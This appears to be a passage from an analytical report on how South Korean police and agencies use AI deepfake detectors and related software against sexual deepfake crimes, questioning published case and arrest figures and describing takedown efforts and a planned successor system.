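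It is therefore unclear what the police counted to reach 1,636. Korean uses the same counting word, *geon*, for criminal cases, requests and individual items, so they may have meant 1,636 analyses, several of which could belong to one case. There is also no breakdown by type of crime. Most of the investigations were probably about sexual deepfakes, because election cases were rarer. The police investigated 113 people over deepfakes in the elections of 2025 and 2026 combined, which would be only 7 percent of the total if there was one investigation per person. Some of the rest could have been about fraud.

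Even if all 1,636 were sexual deepfake cases, officers must have handled many others without the detector. In the year to October 2025 alone, 1,827 offences were recorded, more than the detector's total for almost two and a half years.

The police credited detection software with 419 arrests and, according to 조, detained 17 of the suspects. These arrests are also weak evidence of what the detector contributed. ThreatCluster describes the software as one of three layers, along with forensic video analysis and digital forensics, which typically means recovering data from phones and computers. Officers may have run clips through the detector in cases they would have solved anyway with data from a seized phone.

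The pace of arrests did not rise either. The 419 arrests between January and July 2026 average 60 a month, half the rate of the year to October 2025. The two totals may not cover the same offences, and the newer one may include only cases in which officers used the software. Arrests for all digital sexual violence also seem to have slowed. 서울신문's *사이버성폭력 피의자 절반이 10대…해외 서버·SNS 유포망 집중 수사* (2026) gives a total of 1,506 by mid-June, about seven months into the new crackdown, compared with 3,557 in the whole of the previous one.

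The police were still using the system they introduced in 2024 when the NOI presented its next plans in October 2026, according to *딥페이크 성범죄물 반드시 잡힌다* (김아린, 2026). The article describes existing detection as focused on video and images, with voice and text still to be added. This suggests that checking voice recordings never became a major use of the police detector, although DeepBrain AI sells that function.

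### What a verdict adds to an investigation

Victims usually don't need software to know that an image is fake. *어느 날 내가 딥페이크 피해자가 됐다* (김민아 and 안희정, 2026) describes a woman who heard from a friend that a sexual image with her face was circulating on Telegram. Somebody had made it from an ordinary photo she had posted on social media. She needed to secure evidence, get the image deleted, find out who was responsible and stop it from spreading again.

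Undercover work often leads police to the offender. In December 2025, Busan police got a court's permission to enter a Telegram room under false identities (채명준, 2026, *'AI 성착취물 유포' 현직 경찰관 구속*). The investigation led to the September 2026 arrest of a serving officer at Seoul's Dongdaemun police station. Police accuse him of making more than 400 sexual deepfakes of people he knew (Jung Da-hyun, 2026, *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*).

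Undercover operations had already produced more than 1,400 arrests, according to Daum's *Over 1,400 busted as police go undercover in war on deepfake porn*. In it, law professor Lee Keun-woo compares the operations to patrols in a high-crime area and argues that the police can't just wait for victims to report a crime. Since June 2025, the police have also been able to use undercover operations when the victims are adults.

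Investigators also need platforms to hand over information about their users. Foreign messaging services and platforms answered only 58 percent of 26,697 data requests, according to police figures presented at an Amnesty International forum in August 2026. The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026) reports that Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, called for liaison offices in the countries where the big platforms are based. He also wanted South Korea to join the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cross-border cybercrime investigations.

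A detector is more useful once the police have the files. Investigators found the Dongdaemun officer with about 5,600 images and videos, including roughly 2,600 deepfakes, 1,600 items of child sexual abuse material and 1,300 illegally filmed videos. Deepfakes of adults and secret recordings of adults fall under different offences, so investigators have to work out which files are synthetic. The police haven't said how they sorted these. The software needs up to 10 minutes per clip, so it would save little time on clips an investigator could judge at a glance, but it could help with doubtful ones.

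Whether a file is real or synthetic matters less when the victim is a minor, because the police count sexual deepfakes of children as child sexual exploitation material.

A verdict could also help when people disagree about whether footage is real. A man who secretly filmed a woman might claim that AI made the video, or a victim's classmates might refuse to believe that a video of her is fake, in which case a "fake" verdict could support her account. But nearly all the clips that victims report as deepfakes probably are deepfakes, so most "real" verdicts on them would be wrong, as in the earlier example with 90 percent fakes. An officer should not doubt a victim because of such a verdict. Whatever the verdict, the police would need other proof in court, since they don't treat the software's results as direct evidence.

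The detector might contribute more by identifying how someone made a deepfake. DeepBrain AI says its software reports the type of synthesis, and ThreatCluster mentions that the police analyze which AI tools offenders used. If several videos share traces of an unusual tool, investigators may have reason to look for a common source. But no published case shows that such analysis led to a suspect.

### Finding and deleting the images

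Victims also need the images taken down, and their number is growing. By August 2026, more than 17,000 sexual deepfake videos had come up for review by the media regulator that year, more than in all of 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026).

For sexual deepfakes, the government chose the National Forensic Service's detection model rather than the police's software. In June 2026 the Interior Ministry agreed to share that model with the gender equality ministry and the media regulator. A suspicious video now gets a first automated check, and the result is used for deletion, blocking and victim support, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Use 'AI Deepfake Analysis Model' to Respond to Sexual Crimes*. The gender equality ministry was already using detection models from private companies and planned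 to keep them.

It is unclear how much authentication helps with deletion, since victims have good reason to want a sexual video removed whether it is real or fake. The larger gains so far have come from automating the search and the paperwork. The National Center for Digital Sexual Crime Response, which supports victims, uses AI to monitor posts with about 220 keywords, analyze text and images, and draft reports for its staff to check. Each worker now processes an average of 202 cases a day, up from 21 in 2025, according to *Inside AI-powered fight against digital sex crimes* (Jung Min-ho, 2026).

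However, faster requests do not guarantee removal. In 2025, 28.5 percent of the center's takedown requests went unfulfilled. At least 95.5 percent of the websites whose servers it could locate were hosted abroad. Kim Byung-joon of the Korea Communications Standards Commission, who works on stopping the spread of such material, told the Amnesty forum that foreign sites rarely comply and that there is no practical way to force them. The commission can have Korean internet providers block a page, but the original often stays online.

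In August 2024, 84 women's organisations issued a joint statement that blamed the sexual deepfake crisis on "structural gender discrimination" and said the solution was gender equality.

### The program for seized files

In July 2026 the NOI announced another AI program for sex crime investigations. It searches seized files for nudity, gives a probability for each result and drafts the documents that investigators need for evidence. An investigator then decides whether the material is sexual exploitation. Unlike the police detector, the program does not judge whether a video is real or synthetic.

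The police developed the program while investigating people who had hacked more than 120,000 home cameras and sold sexual footage from them. Investigators had to find the relevant recordings in a huge amount of seized material. In the police's example, the program cut the time needed to search 4,215 videos totaling 403 hours and write up the findings from 320 hours to three, according to Kim (2026), in *Police deploy an AI detection program to tackle sexual exploitation materials*.

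This is much clearer evidence of a benefit than anything the police have published about their deepfake detector, because it compares the same task with and without the software. It still leaves out how many illegal videos the program missed and how often it flagged harmless ones. Officers could use the two programs together, one to find sexual videos on a seized computer and the other to check the doubtful ones for signs of synthesis, but whether they do is not public.

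### The upgrade and the successor

The police included the 500 million won upgrade and the 9.1 billion won project in their budget plan in response to the 2024 crisis. The Korea Times reported that the new system would get 2.7 billion won in 2025. The Star reported that it would get that amount every year until 2027, but this is probably wrong, because the total would be only 8.1 billion won rather than 9.1 billion.

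The police have said little about what the upgrade achieved. In October 2026 they said they were continually adapting the detector to Korean conditions, but they gave no new accuracy rate to compare with the 80 percent figure from March 2024.

In September 2024 the police presented the new system as a way to fight digital sex crimes. By February 2025 the plan also covered misinformation and included using generative AI to trace the origins of online echo chambers, The Korea Times reported. The police expect to finish the system in December 2027.

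They are developing it with the police of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state. The partners held their opening meeting in Seoul in May 2025 and planned to spend that year building datasets and detection models for deepfake videos, cloned voices and fake news. They then planned to combine the models into one system and test it from 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Police Agency and Germany Begin Development of System*. GippLab, a research group at the University of Göttingen, lists the other participants as the University of Wuppertal, the Korean software company Hancom and three Korean universities: Soongsil, Yonsei and Sungkyunkwan.

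The Göttingen team is building a dataset of fake images, text and speech, as well as videos with matching cloned voices. SUB Göttingen's *Development of Falsely Manipulated Content Authenticity System* explains that existing detectors often do badly on real cases because their training data is biased or insufficient. The police had promoted their first detector for its Korean data, while the new dataset focuses on Western sources. This choice fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that mixed training data works best.

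In October 2026 the NOI added plans to place specialist AI analysts in every provincial police agency and give investigators more training. It is also developing forensic tools to trace how a deepfake was made and distributed. If they work, these tools could help investigators find the people responsible, which a verdict of real or fake cannot do.
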